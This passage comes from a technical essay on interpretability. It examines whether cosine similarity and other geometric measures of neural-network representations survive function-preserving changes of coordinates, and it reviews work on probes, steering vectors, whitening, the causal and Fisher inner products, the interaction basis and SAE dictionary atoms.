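*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) attributes the problem to the training objective rather than the cosine. If training keeps the embeddings at unit length, as in contrastive models such as CLIP, rescaling the dimensions would break that constraint. Normalising after training does not fix the problem, because unequal scaling has already changed the directions. The proof has gaps, because some unequal rescalings preserve unit length. For example, the unit vectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71)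 are at right angles. Multiplying the first coordinate by 1.22 and the second by 0.71 gives (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which still have unit length but a cosine of 0.5. No such rescaling is possible with many items in varied directions, so the argument should hold for realistic data.

### Same predictions, different neighbours

Cain measured how much cosines can change in two trained networks. The first was a two-layer network for Digits, a data set of small handwritten numerals, and the second was a small convolutional network that reached 68% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Cain applied an invertible matrix after a hidden layer and put its inverse in the classifier. Every prediction stayed the same, and the output scores changed only by rounding error.

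| | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute change in cosine between two inputs | 0.133 | 0.050 |
| Overlap of the ten nearest neighbours before and after | 0.721 | 0.723 |

The overlap is the number of inputs on both lists of neighbours divided by the number on at least one list. Cain reads a score of 0.72 as a change in about 28% of neighbours, but the 28% is a share of the two lists combined. Two lists of ten that share m inputs have an overlap of m/(20 − m), so a score of 0.72 means about 1.6 of the ten neighbours were replaced.

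Cain then varied the matrix's condition number, its largest stretch divided by its smallest. At a condition number of 1, the matrix is a rotation and the cosines did not change. At 20, the mean change in cosine on CIFAR-10 was only 0.08, but the overlap fell to 0.63 and 37% of inputs had a different nearest neighbour. Neighbours are often nearly tied, so a small change in cosine can reorder them.

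These networks are small, and Cain transformed only one layer at a time, using maps inserted by hand. Most of these maps are changes of description rather than built-in symmetries. Cain also chose the condition number of 20 rather than estimating it from differences between separately trained networks. The experiments show that cosines can change a lot while the function stays the same, but they don't measure how much cosines vary among trained networks.

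### The residual stream and attention keys

The built-in symmetries of the residual stream in a model with RMSNorm are similarity transformations, which preserve every cosine. In *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, Karasan (2026) rotated the residual streams of five language models. Scores that depend only on dot products between activations stayed numerically the same, while a count based on shuffling individual coordinates often changed. In a model with LayerNorm, the all-ones component of the stream can also change without affecting the model's output, so researchers have to remove it before computing a cosine.

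Cosines between attention keys depend on the basis, but they can still be useful. A language model caches the keys and values of earlier tokens, and this cache grows with the length of the text. In *KeyDiff*, Park, Jones and colleagues (2025) save memory by dropping tokens whose keys have a high average cosine with the other keys, because they found that distinctive keys tend to receive more attention. On two Llama models, their method cut the cache by about 23% and lowered the score on a benchmark of long texts by less than 0.04%.

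Suppose a cache has room for only one of the keys (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 3). Their average cosines with the other two are 0.51, 0.80 and 0.61, so this rule keeps the first key, which has the lowest average. If we divide the second coordinate of every key by ten and multiply that of every query by ten, all attention scores stay the same. But the averages become 0.976, 0.988 and 0.970, so the rule keeps the third key instead. Rotary position encoding does not prevent this if the two coordinates belong to planes that rotate at different rates, because each plane can still be rescaled separately without changing the scores.

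Yao and colleagues prove that without rotary encoding, no fixed inner product on keys is invariant. The architecture lets us multiply all keys by c and divide all queries by c. An inner product b(k, k′) would become c²b(k, k′), so it could stay the same for every c only if it were always zero. This uniform scaling preserves angles, but the architecture also allows unequal stretching, which changes them.

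They suggest replacing the cosine with a distance that takes the queries into account:

d(k, k′)² = the average of (qᵀk − qᵀk′)² over the model's queries q.

This is the mean squared change in attention score when one key replaces the other. The opposite change in the queries cancels any stretching of the keys, so two networks that differ only in this way would drop the same tokens.

This is consistent with KeyDiff's good results, which are evidence about the coordinates that ordinary training produces. Kim found that paired attention matrices in public models are close to balanced, which suggests that training seldom ends at extreme scales. But the cosine between two keys cannot by itself explain how attention works if it can change while the attention scores stay the same.

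### Probes and steering vectors

A probe is a readout w used to detect a concept, and a steering vector v is a displacement added to the activations to make the model express that concept. Both are lists of d numbers, and researchers often compare them by cosine. But a change of coordinates affects them differently, because it transforms steering vectors as directions and probes as readouts.

In the cat-and-car layer, the cat direction v and the cat readout w start with a cosine of 1. After the rotation and the tripling, they are (0.71, 2.12) and (0.71, 0.24), with a cosine of 0.60. Their dot product, w·v, is 1 in both cases. It is how much the probe's score rises when we add v to the activations.

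One might hope for some cleverer rule that turns every probe into a steering vector and works in all coordinates. Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions there is none, apart from the useless rule that always returns zero. In two dimensions, the argument goes as follows:

- Let the probe be w = (1, 0), which reads off the first coordinate, and suppose that the rule returns the vector (p, q).
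- Change the activations from (x, y) to (x, ax + by), where b is not zero. The first coordinate stays the same, so the probe is still (1, 0), and the rule must still return (p, q).
- A steering vector has to change along with the activations, so (p, q) must also equal (p, ap + bq) for every a and every nonzero b.
- With b = 1, this requires ap = 0 for every a, so p is zero. Then bq = q for every nonzero b, so q is zero too.

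An inner product gives a rule for matching probes with steering vectors. Under the ordinary dot product, a probe and its matching steering vector have the same coordinates. This is reasonable for comparing directions in the residual stream, because rotations and uniform rescalings preserve the cosine between a probe and a steering vector. Adding the probe's weights to the activations requires a further assumption, because the length of the weights then matters too. If we double all activations, we must double a steering vector to preserve its effect but halve a probe's weights to preserve its output.

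Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, call adding a probe to an activation a type mismatch. They added a probe for "dog instead of cat" to the embedding of "a photo of one cat" in MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches text with images. The top-ranked image showed a cat and a dog together before it changed to dogs. They propose deriving the geometry from the model's output probabilities instead.

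The best probe and the best steering vector also differ for a statistical reason. Suppose that true statements differ from false ones by (1, 1) on average, and that within each group the variance is 1 along the first coordinate and 9 along the second. The best linear probe divides each coordinate of the difference by its variance, which reduces the weight on the noisier second coordinate and gives (1, 0.11). This direction is good for detecting true statements, but adding it to the activations would move the second coordinate only about a ninth as far as the first, even though true and false statements differ equally in both.

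Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. If Δμ is the difference between the means of two groups of texts and Σ is the covariance within the groups, they used the directions

(Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

for a range of values of λ. Small values give probes that correct for noise, and large values approach the plain mean difference. When Σ is invertible and λ is zero, the formula transforms as a readout should, while Δμ transforms as a displacement. The directions in between mix the two kinds of object, and the identity matrix I in the formula is where the ordinary inner product comes in.

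For a fair comparison of steering, each vector was scaled to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. The best probes ranked a random example with the concept above a random one without it in 96–98% of cases, and the mean difference did so in 60–89%. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best directions for steering were closer to the mean difference than the best directions for probing were. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21–64% of the mean difference's effect on the model's answers, but for sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference.

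Steering vectors and probes also transfer to another model by different rules. Sadeghi and Becker fitted a linear map M from model A's activations to model B's, and a separate map N from B back to A. A steering vector v becomes Mv in model B, but a probe w becomes Nᵀw, because the probe is applied to model A's activations as N reconstructs them from model B's. The two rules agree if M is a rotation and N is its inverse.

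The raw cosines between probes and steering vectors can be tiny. In Llama-3.1-8B, *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) found average absolute cosines of 0.025 to 0.037 between probes for human values and the shifts in activation when the model writes text that emphasises those values. For random pairs of directions in that model's 4,096 dimensions, the average would be about 0.012.

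*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) found that the cosine between a direction that detects a concept and one that controls the model's behavior does not predict how hard the concept is to steer. Gemma 2-2B separates real from invented entities perfectly, but a direction that detects the difference had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction that makes the model refuse to answer. Even a second detector that also separated them almost perfectly had a cosine of only 0.11 with the first. For the choice between plain and fenced JSON output, a single direction both detected and controlled the format, but a direction computed from the activations for the same contrast was nearly perpendicular to it. A low cosine can therefore simply mean that two methods picked different directions from a large set that work.

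### Different steering vectors, similar behaviour

The same problem affects steering vectors even when nobody changes the coordinates. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue that a model's behaviour cannot single out one vector as the model's representation of a concept. For a small steering strength α, the output scores are approximately

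o ≈ o₀ + αJv,

where o₀ holds the scores without steering and J describes how the scores respond to small changes in the activations. If some vector n satisfies Jn = 0, then J(v + n) = Jv, so v and v + n have the same effect. Adding different multiples of n gives infinitely many equivalent steering vectors, which point in different directions.

The algebra is correct for a single prompt, but J differs between prompts, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt may affect another. At the last layer of a model with RMSNorm, for example, lengthening the final vector h does not change the output, so Jh = 0. But h is different for every prompt, and to establish full equivalence, Venkatesh and Kurapath would need a single direction that J maps to zero on all prompts.

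They also tested five traits, such as formality and politeness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. For each trait, they computed a steering vector from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts, added random vectors at right angles to it, and used classifiers to score the texts generated with the original and altered vectors. The scores differed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, and differences below 0.2 are negligible by convention. They then compared each steering vector with the first principal component of the same activations. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait scores never differed by more than about 0.25 standard deviations.

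Behaviour can differ even when trait scores are similar. When the added vector was as long as the steering vector, it changed the next-token scores by 54–105% as much as the steering vector did. The classifiers did not detect most of this change because they measure only one trait. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the method could just as well return the opposite vector, which should push the trait the other way. Two such vectors may therefore get similar scores because neither moved the trait much.

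The experiments support a narrower claim, that a vector's success in changing one trait is weak evidence for its exact direction. This matters when comparing two concepts by the cosine between their steering vectors. Even in the residual stream, where the symmetries preserve that cosine, another vector with much the same effect on the trait could give a different value. The cosines between atoms of separately trained dictionaries raise a similar question.

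### What needs no inner product

Some claims about features hold in any linear coordinates, because they rely only on adding vectors, multiplying them by numbers and applying readouts. Earlier examples covered rank and the value of a readout. Two more such properties concern subspaces:

- **Span.** A head's key matrix W_K reads only part of the residual stream, the span of its rows. Replacing W_K by AW_K can change every angle between keys, but not this span.
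- **Containment.** If the direction for "parrot" lies in the subspace for "bird", it stays there, since the map moves both together. The number of dimensions that two subspaces share is also invariant.

Readouts can often replace angles for checking whether features interfere. In the original cat-and-car layer, the two feature directions are at right angles, which suggests that the features do not interfere. After the rotation and the tripling, the angle is only 37 degrees. But the cat readout still returns 0 along the car direction, since (0.71, 0.24)·(−0.71, 2.12) = 0, so adding more car to the activations does not change the cat score.

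But these properties are coarse. For example, any 4,096 independent directions in a 4,096-dimensional space have the same span. None of the four properties can rank features by similarity, so a researcher who wants to say that "cat" is closer to "dog" than to "car" still has to choose an inner product and justify it.

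## Can the data or the model supply a preferred geometry?

Instead of picking an inner product by hand, a researcher can compute one from the data or from the network. Write the inner product of two directions as uᵀMv. If the activations change from h to Ah, the directions become Au and Av, and the value survives if M becomes A⁻ᵀMA⁻¹:

(Au)ᵀ(A⁻ᵀMA⁻¹)(Av) = uᵀMv.

The ordinary dot product fails this test because its M is the identity matrix in all coordinates. Several other matrices pass it. Researchers have computed them from the spread of the activations, the model's output vectors, the sensitivity of its predictions and the atoms of a dictionary. The theorem by Yao and colleagues about attention keys doesn't exclude them, because it concerns a fixed inner product, whereas these matrices change with the coordinates. But each requires the researcher to choose something else, such as a data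 set, and features that are similar under one matrix may not be similar under another.

### Whitening

Whitening subtracts the mean of the activations and multiplies by Σ^(−1/2), the inverse square root of their covariance matrix Σ, so that every direction has variance 1. The dot product of two whitened directions is uᵀΣ⁻¹v. A change of coordinates by A turns Σ into AΣAᵀ, whose inverse is A⁻ᵀΣ⁻¹A⁻¹. M has to transform this way, so no invertible linear map changes uᵀΣ⁻¹v.

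In the cat-and-car layer, the two coordinates each have variance 0.69, and their covariance is −0.56, negative because no photograph shows both a cat and a car. The inverse of Σ has 4.4 on the diagonal and 3.6 elsewhere, so the cosine between the cat and car directions is 3.6/4.4, or 0.82. Rotating the layer and tripling one coordinate changed the ordinary angle from 90 to 37 degrees but does not change this cosine.

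Four other photographs show an empty street (0, 0), a small cat (1, 0), a small car (0, 1), and a small cat on a small car (1, 1). Their coordinates are uncorrelated, so the cosine is 0. The network and the two directions have not changed, so whitening has replaced a dependence on coordinates with a dependence on data. The result also depends on whether the researcher subtracts the mean. The original photographs give a cosine of 0 too if the average of hhᵀ replaces Σ, and this version is invariant to every invertible linear map, just as the version with Σ is.

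For two readouts w and w′, the corresponding inner product wᵀΣw′ is the covariance of their outputs across the data, so the cosine between the readouts is the correlation between their outputs.

Whitening fixes angles and lengths but not axes. If Σ^(−1/2) whitens the activations, so does QΣ^(−1/2) for any rotation Q. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Gauge-Invariant Representation Holonomy*, show that this is the only freedom left. If the activations change by A and their covariance becomes Σ′, the new whitened activations are the old ones multiplied by

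Q = Σ′^(−1/2) A Σ^(1/2),

and QQᵀ = Σ′^(−1/2) AΣAᵀ Σ′^(−1/2) is the identity. Distances between whitened activations are therefore well defined, but "whitened neuron 1" is not, and a coherence score for it can change just as the toy coherence score did under rotation.

Sevetlidis and Pavlidis use whitening in a measure of how much features twist as an input moves around a small loop. Their proof of invariance requires whitening with the full covariance matrix, but their main experiments only divide each coordinate by its standard deviation. This removes the effect of rescaling individual axes, but not the effect of a general linear map. They report similar results with full whitening.

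Labels can fix the remaining rotation. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) builds a whitening layer into an image classifier and rotates its axes to align with labelled examples of chosen concepts. The similarity between images of different concepts, divided by the similarity between images of the same concept, averaged 0.35 in this layer and 0.94 in standard networks. But people chose the concepts, and the network was trained with this layer, so the method doesn't reveal axes that an ordinary network already has.

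Whitening also gives every direction the same weight, which can keep a few dominant directions from inflating a score. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) whitens embeddings for this reason before scoring how well they split into a sum of one part per concept. In two constructed examples with noise, whitening changed the score to 0.509 and 0.564, while an exact sum still scored 1. However, whitening enlarges directions that contain little except noise.

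With too few inputs, whitening is subject to the limit that Kornblith and colleagues proved for all measures with this invariance. For example, if the activations for three photographs form a triangle in a two-neuron layer, they always form an equilateral triangle after whitening.

### The causal inner product

Whitening makes uncorrelated features perpendicular, but this doesn't justify treating them that way. Park, Choe and Veitch started with a requirement about meaning and arrived at a whitening of the model's output vectors.

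As before, g(y) is the output vector that a language model uses to score the next token y. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) defines two concepts as causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. A word's language and its gender are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist, but "mammal" and "animal" are not, because every mammal is an animal.

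Each concept has an output direction γ and a steering direction λ. The output direction is a difference such as g(queen) − g(king), and acts as a readout on the final vector. The steering direction changes the concept without changing any concept separable from it. In the formulation of *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), λᵀγ is positive when λ and γ belong to the same concept and zero when they belong to two separable concepts.

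Park, Choe and Veitch require the output directions of separable concepts to be orthogonal. To find an inner product that meets this requirement, suppose there are as many mutually separable concepts as dimensions, with linearly independent output directions. The output directions form the columns of a matrix Γ, and the steering directions form the columns of Λ, scaled so that λᵀγ = 1 for each concept.

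- The conditions on λ and γ say that ΛᵀΓ is the identity, so Λ = Γ⁻ᵀ.
- Draw a token at random from the vocabulary, and assume that the values λᵀg(y) for separable concepts are uncorrelated. If Σ_g is the covariance of the output vectors, then ΛᵀΣ_gΛ = E, where E is diagonal.
- Substituting Λ gives Γ⁻¹Σ_gΓ⁻ᵀ = E. Taking inverses gives ΓᵀΣ_g⁻¹Γ = E⁻¹, which is also diagonal.

So separable concepts are orthogonal under the inner product γᵀΣ_g⁻¹γ′. Any invertible linear change of the output vectors leaves this inner product unchanged, by the same algebra as before, and so does adding one constant vector to all of them. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that neither change needs to affect the model's output probabilities.

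The derivation also shows how to turn a readout into a steering vector. It implies that Σ_g⁻¹Γ = ΛE⁻¹, so multiplying a concept's output direction by Σ_g⁻¹ gives its steering direction up to length. The conversion needs Σ_g because no rule that uses only the readout works in all coordinates.

Orthogonality alone doesn't determine the inner product. For any diagonal matrix F with positive entries, Γ⁻ᵀFΓ⁻¹ also makes the output directions orthogonal. The assumption about random tokens selects Σ_g⁻¹, and it gives a rare word fragment as much weight as "the". The construction also applies only to the last layer. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that it is unclear how to choose an inner product for hidden states.

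Park, Choe and Veitch found that separable concepts were nearly orthogonal under their inner product. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, reply that such results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces" and also appear where they should not. A short calculation shows how whitening contributes to this:

- Whiten the output vectors of N tokens in d dimensions, so that the average of zzᵀ is the identity.
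- The average squared dot product over all pairs, counting each token's pair with itself, is then exactly d.
- If the whitened vectors have equal lengths, each squared length is d, so the average squared cosine is d/d² = 1/d.

No arrangement of vectors has a lower average. In 4,096 dimensions, this average corresponds to a typical cosine of about 0.016, regardless of what the tokens mean. Differences between random pairs of tokens behave nearly the same way, so two arbitrary "concepts" will usually look perpendicular too.

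The same doubt applies to a later claim about hierarchies. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, by Park, Choe and colleagues, extends the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal". It reports that the vector from "animal" to "mammal" is nearly perpendicular to the vector for "animal". Replacing "animal" with a random vector r removes this right angle, but *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) observes that this mostly shows that r is not zero. If m is the vector for "mammal", then (m − r)ᵀr = mᵀr − rᵀr. In high dimensions the first term is close to zero, which leaves roughly −rᵀr, the negative of r's squared length.

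These objections weaken the evidence for the causal inner product but do not show that it is wrong. Near-orthogonality supports it only if separable concepts are closer to perpendicular than random ones. A more informative test would be whether Σ_g⁻¹ turns readouts into steering vectors that do not change other concepts.

### Distance measured in output probabilities

The causal inner product corresponds to the inner product λᵀΣ_gλ′ on final vectors. This measures how a step changes the tokens' scores, with equal weight on every token. Weighting the tokens by the model's probabilities instead gives the Fisher metric, which measures how much a step changes the predictions.

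For the final vector, the Fisher metric is the matrix H, the covariance of the output vectors g(y) when y is drawn from the model's predicted distribution p. An earlier activation h affects the final vector through the Jacobian J. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, therefore uses the matrix

G = JᵀHJ,

called the pullback of the Fisher metric. For a small step δ, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is approximately ½δᵀGδ.

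Suppose a model chooses between the tokens "cat" and "car", with output vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and gives each a probability of one half. At the last layer, G has 0.25 on the diagonal and −0.25 elsewhere. A step along (1, 1) has length zero, because raising both scores equally changes no probability. A step along (1, −1) has a positive length. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, every entry of G is about 25 times smaller, so the same step is much shorter. The geometry therefore varies with the prompt.

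Multiplying the activations by an invertible matrix A turns J into JA⁻¹ and G into A⁻ᵀGA⁻¹, so the length of a step doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. Picozzi compared predicted with actual divergence in 99 combinations of model, layer and prompt. The ratio of actual to predicted had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

Ranking directions by the eigenvalues of G to find which matter most gives a result that depends on the coordinates. If G is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, doubling the first coordinate of the activations makes both entries 1, so the two directions tie. Only the number of nonzero eigenvalues stays the same under every invertible linear map. Picozzi avoids this problem at the last layer by first standardising the output vectors. This in effect whitens them by Σ_g, so the resulting spectrum relies on the same equal weighting of tokens as the causal inner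 product.

Coordinates also return when G has to be inverted. Suppose we want to change some quantity, such as the model's preference for true answers, while disturbing its predictions as little as possible. If q is the gradient of that quantity, the best small step is proportional to G⁻¹q. This is unstable when some directions barely affect the output, so Picozzi uses

(G + αR)⁻¹q,

where α is a positive number and R is a reference metric. If R changes to A⁻ᵀRA⁻¹, the step moves correctly with the coordinates. If the researcher uses the identity for R in the new coordinates as well, the step is the one that the old coordinates would give with R = AᵀA. The choice of coordinates has become a choice of reference metric.

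For example, suppose G is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.01, q = (1, 0.1), α = 0.1, and R is the identity. The step is (0.91, 0.91). If we multiply the second coordinate by ten, recompute the step with R still the identity, and convert the result back to the original coordinates, we get (0.91, 0.01), which is almost entirely along the first axis. Without damping, both calculations give (1, 10).

Picozzi found the same thing in a numerical test. Transforming R along with the activations reproduced the original direction to within 10⁻¹², while resetting R to the identity changed the direction substantially. The other experiments use R = I in the model's own coordinates. This is defensible for most of them because they intervene on the residual stream, where rotations leave the identity unchanged and a uniform rescaling only requires a different α. The choice would need another justification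 at a reading point where the architecture allows unequal stretching.

With this choice, steps based on G accumulated 11 to 127 times less KL divergence than ordinary gradient steps that produced the same intended change. Picozzi took many small steps in this comparison and recomputed the direction after each. The method is designed to minimise this divergence, so its generalisation to new prompts is more informative. Updates computed from four prompts moved eight unseen prompts in the intended direction, on average, in all 24 settings tested.

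The same metric can score features by their effect. In 303 tests, Picozzi switched off one active SAE feature at a time in Pythia-410M. The estimated effect was ½δᵀGδ, where δ is the change made by switching off the feature. This estimate had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the actual change in the model's predictions, compared with 0.896 for the feature's activation strength.

As Picozzi acknowledges, such a score measures a feature's effect on the output but not what the feature represents. The metric also depends only on the model's next-token prediction. A feature the model stores for use several words later can therefore have almost no length, and two features with the same effect on the next token are at distance zero even if they have different meanings.

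Comparing models by their outputs avoids internal coordinates. For each of ten models with different architectures, Picozzi computed the distance between the predicted distributions for every pair of 200 sentence beginnings. Between pairs of models, these distances had an average rank correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.62 for distances between middle-layer activations. But this comparison cannot show whether the models reach similar predictions in similar ways.

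### The interaction basis

The covariance Σ and the Fisher metric G each fix an inner product but no axes. Together they can fix both, because they transform in opposite ways. When the activations are multiplied by an invertible matrix A, the product ΣG becomes AΣGA⁻¹, so its eigenvalues stay the same and its eigenvectors move with the activations. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel et al., 2024) uses a closely related pair of matrices to define the "interaction basis".

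They wanted to remove the parts of a network's description that don't affect its behaviour. If the activations never vary in some direction, or the output ignores that direction, some of the weights can change freely. Under two assumptions of statistical independence, an approximation to the curvature of the loss splits into a matrix for the activations and one for the gradients. The basis is built as follows:

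- Compute S, the average of hhᵀ over a data set. Whiten the activations with S and drop directions in which they are always zero.
- Compute M, the average of JᵀJ, where J is now the Jacobian of the network's outputs with respect to the whitened activations.
- Rotate to the eigenvectors of M. Drop those with eigenvalue zero, since the output doesn't depend on them.

A final step rescales the remaining axes. The basis is invariant to every invertible linear map of the activations, up to the signs of the axes, because whitening removes all of the map's effect except a rotation Q. This rotation changes the matrix M to QMQᵀ, so the eigenvectors rotate by Q as well, and each activation keeps the same coordinates along them.

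The argument fails if M has repeated eigenvalues. For the original cat-and-car photographs, S is 1.25 times the identity. Suppose the next step doubles the cat value and leaves the car value unchanged. The eigenvalues of M after whitening are then 5 and 1.25, and the method returns cat and car as the axes. If the next step treats cats and cars alike, both eigenvalues are 1.25. Every direction is then an eigenvector, so "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" are as valid as cat and car. Almost equal eigenvalues cause a similar problem in practice, because a small change in the data can rotate the axes a long way.

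The matrix M also weights all of the network's outputs equally, whereas the Fisher metric weights them by their effect on probabilities. The method returns at most as many axes as the layer has dimensions, so it cannot represent features in superposition.

*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) tested a version that uses gradients to the next layer instead of to the final output, and compared it with principal components.

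The clearest success was on small networks trained to classify CIFAR-10 images. The new basis needed fewer connections between layers than principal components did, in every layer and for all five random seeds. It also had a single direction in each layer that separated animals from vehicles, whereas principal components spread this distinction over several directions. In the last layer, this single direction classified the two groups almost as well as the whole network, with an AUROC of 0.932 against 0.946. (AUROC is the chance that a random example of one group scores higher than a random example of the other.) Setting the value along this direction to its average for the correct group raised accuracy on the ten classes from 47.6% to 54.6%.

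Results were mixed for transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113, a task whose features are waves of known frequencies. Across five networks, the middle layer had about 14 irrelevant features in the principal component basis and three in the new one. But the new features were not clearly more likely to represent a single frequency. The new basis had sparser connections across attention layers in all five networks, but across MLP layers in only three.

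On GPT-2 small, the method gave little benefit. The researchers could remove 80 to 95% of connections in either basis with limited loss of performance, and the new basis was at best slightly better. Its first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, as did the first four principal components. Most of the others had no clear meaning. The researchers concluded that the method in its current form does not suit large language models, and judged SAE features easier to interpret. A basis can therefore be independent of coordinates and take into account what the network computes next, yet still fail to separate concepts.

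Researchers can also decompose the weights instead of the activations, for example by writing a weight matrix as a sum of simpler matrices, W = W₁ + W₂ + …, chosen so that only a few matter for any one input. If the coordinates before the matrix change by A and those after it by B, each part becomes BWᵢA⁻¹, and the parts still add up to the new matrix. But the decomposition is invariant only if the criterion for choosing the parts is invariant too. The rank of a part is invariant, but only rotations preserve its singular values in general. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues sketch a related procedure that rewrites the weights. It disconnects neurons whose activations are combinations of others, and changes basis among ReLU neurons that switch on for exactly the same inputs. They claim that the resulting graph of interactions is invariant to changes of weights that exploit these two redundancies,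 which is narrower than invariance to all linear maps. They consider the procedure too cumbersome for practical use, so they proposed the interaction basis.

### The atomic inner product

An inner product can also come from a dictionary. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, start from the requirement that atoms should be perpendicular and equally long. Let the atoms be the columns of a matrix D. If there are as many atoms as dimensions and their common length is 1, the requirement is DᵀMD = I. Multiplying by D⁻ᵀ on the left and D⁻¹ on the right gives

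M = D⁻ᵀD⁻¹ = (DDᵀ)⁻¹.

They call this the atomic inner product. It has the same form as whitening, with atoms in place of activations. If the atoms change from D to AD, M becomes A⁻ᵀMA⁻¹, so every inner product between atoms stays the same.

When a dictionary has as many atoms as dimensions, their orthogonality is not evidence that the dictionary is good, because any independent atoms are perpendicular under the atomic inner product. For example, (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart by the ordinary inner product but perpendicular by the atomic one. The atomic inner product can distinguish good dictionaries from bad ones only if there are more atoms than dimensions. Hu and colleagues point out that the atoms cannot all be perpendicular in that case, and ask for small overlaps instead.

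They rely on a classical result from signal processing. If every atom has length 1, no input needs more than K active atoms, and the atom overlap μ satisfies

μ < 1/(2K − 1),

then each activation has only one code with at most K active atoms. Hu and colleagues measure μ with the atomic inner product. But with more atoms than dimensions, the atoms no longer have length 1 under this inner product. If there are n atoms in d dimensions, their average squared length is d/n, so a wide dictionary has small products partly because its atoms are short.

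As stated, the condition can therefore accept a dictionary with identical atoms. For example, if a one-dimensional dictionary has two atoms, both equal to 1, then DDᵀ = 2 and their atomic inner product is 1/2. For K = 1, the condition only requires μ to be below 1, so the dictionary satisfies it, although either atom can replace the other in any code. Dividing each product by the atoms' lengths under the same inner product would fix this, since the overlap would then be 1.

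Hu and colleagues score dictionaries on fidelity and stability. Fidelity is R², the share of the activations' variance that the dictionary reconstructs. Stability is the largest quantile q at which the overlap and the number of active atoms satisfy the inequality. The table shows both scores, multiplied by 100 and averaged over six layers of Gemma2-2B on Wikipedia text.

| Type of SAE | Fidelity | Stability |
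|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 75.46 | 85.58 |
| TopK, 50 active atoms | 88.68 | 39.34 |
| JumpReLU | 94.91 | 98.41 |
| BiJumpReLU | 97.25 | 99.78 |

The types use different rules to select active atoms. TopK keeps a fixed number of atoms, JumpReLU keeps those with values above a learned threshold, and BiJumpReLU, which Hu and colleagues introduce, also keeps those with strongly negative values. BiJumpReLU had the highest average on both scores in all eight combinations of model and data set.

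Hu and colleagues also report that neurons have high fidelity but low stability. The low stability is hard to reconcile with the definition. The neuron axes form a complete basis, so D is the identity, every overlap is zero, and the inequality holds for any K. The reported value must depend on another step in the calculation.

The invariance of the inner product doesn't extend to the whole method. Fidelity uses ordinary squared distances, so unequal stretching can change it. The SAEs also learn their atoms by minimising ordinary squared error, so if someone stretches the activations unequally and trains again, the new atoms may not be the old ones multiplied by A. Hu and colleagues divide the activations by a single standard deviation before training, which removes the effect of uniform rescaling but not of unequal stretching.

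Across 40 combinations of data set, model and SAE type, more stable dictionaries also had features that more often stood for one thing, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Within single models, the correlation ranged from 0.37 to 0.93. But stability depends strongly on the number of active atoms. The overlap has to be below 1/99 with 50 active atoms, but only below 1/9 with five. Sparser codes could therefore account for part of the correlation, whichever inner product measures the overlap.

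## What do coherence scores for single features depend on?

A coherence score for a single feature combines how strongly each input activates the feature with how similar those inputs are to each other, so it depends on the inputs, unlike atom overlap. The common scores differ in how they turn activations into weights and in where they get the similarities. These two choices determine which changes of scale or coordinates affect a score, and whether we can use it to tell a learned feature from a random one.

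### From activations to a score

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) score a direction with an interpretability index, which is the average similarity over all pairs of the five images that activate it most. They tried several measures of similarity: the difference in average colour, a perceptual distance called LPIPS that uses the layers of a pretrained image classifier, and whether two images have the same class label.

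The MonoSemanticity score instead weights every pair of test images by the feature's activations. If image n has activation aₙ, and sₙₘ is the cosine between the vectors that a separate encoder assigns to images n and m, we can write such a weighted average as

Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ,

where both sums run over all pairs of different images.

Filus and Pokuciński's Tversky score needs no separate encoder. A feature is active on an image if its activation exceeds the feature's average over the training data. The similarity of two images is the number of features active on both, divided by the number active on at least one. A feature's score is the average similarity over pairs of images that activate it. For example, a feature for bird wings scores higher if the images that activate it also share features for beaks and feathers.

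Gaukstad, Vaupel and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Coherent Representations*, measure how widely a feature's inputs scatter in the activation space itself. They put non-negative activations in a matrix with one row rᵢ per input and one column per feature. If the feature's activations are aᵢ, input i gets the weight vᵢ = aᵢ²/Σaₖ². With μ as the weighted average of the rows and d as the average distance between rows, the scatter is

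Σ vᵢ‖rᵢ − μ‖² / d².

A low value means the feature responds to one region of the space. Sparsity alone doesn't ensure this, because the few inputs that activate a sparse feature can lie far apart.

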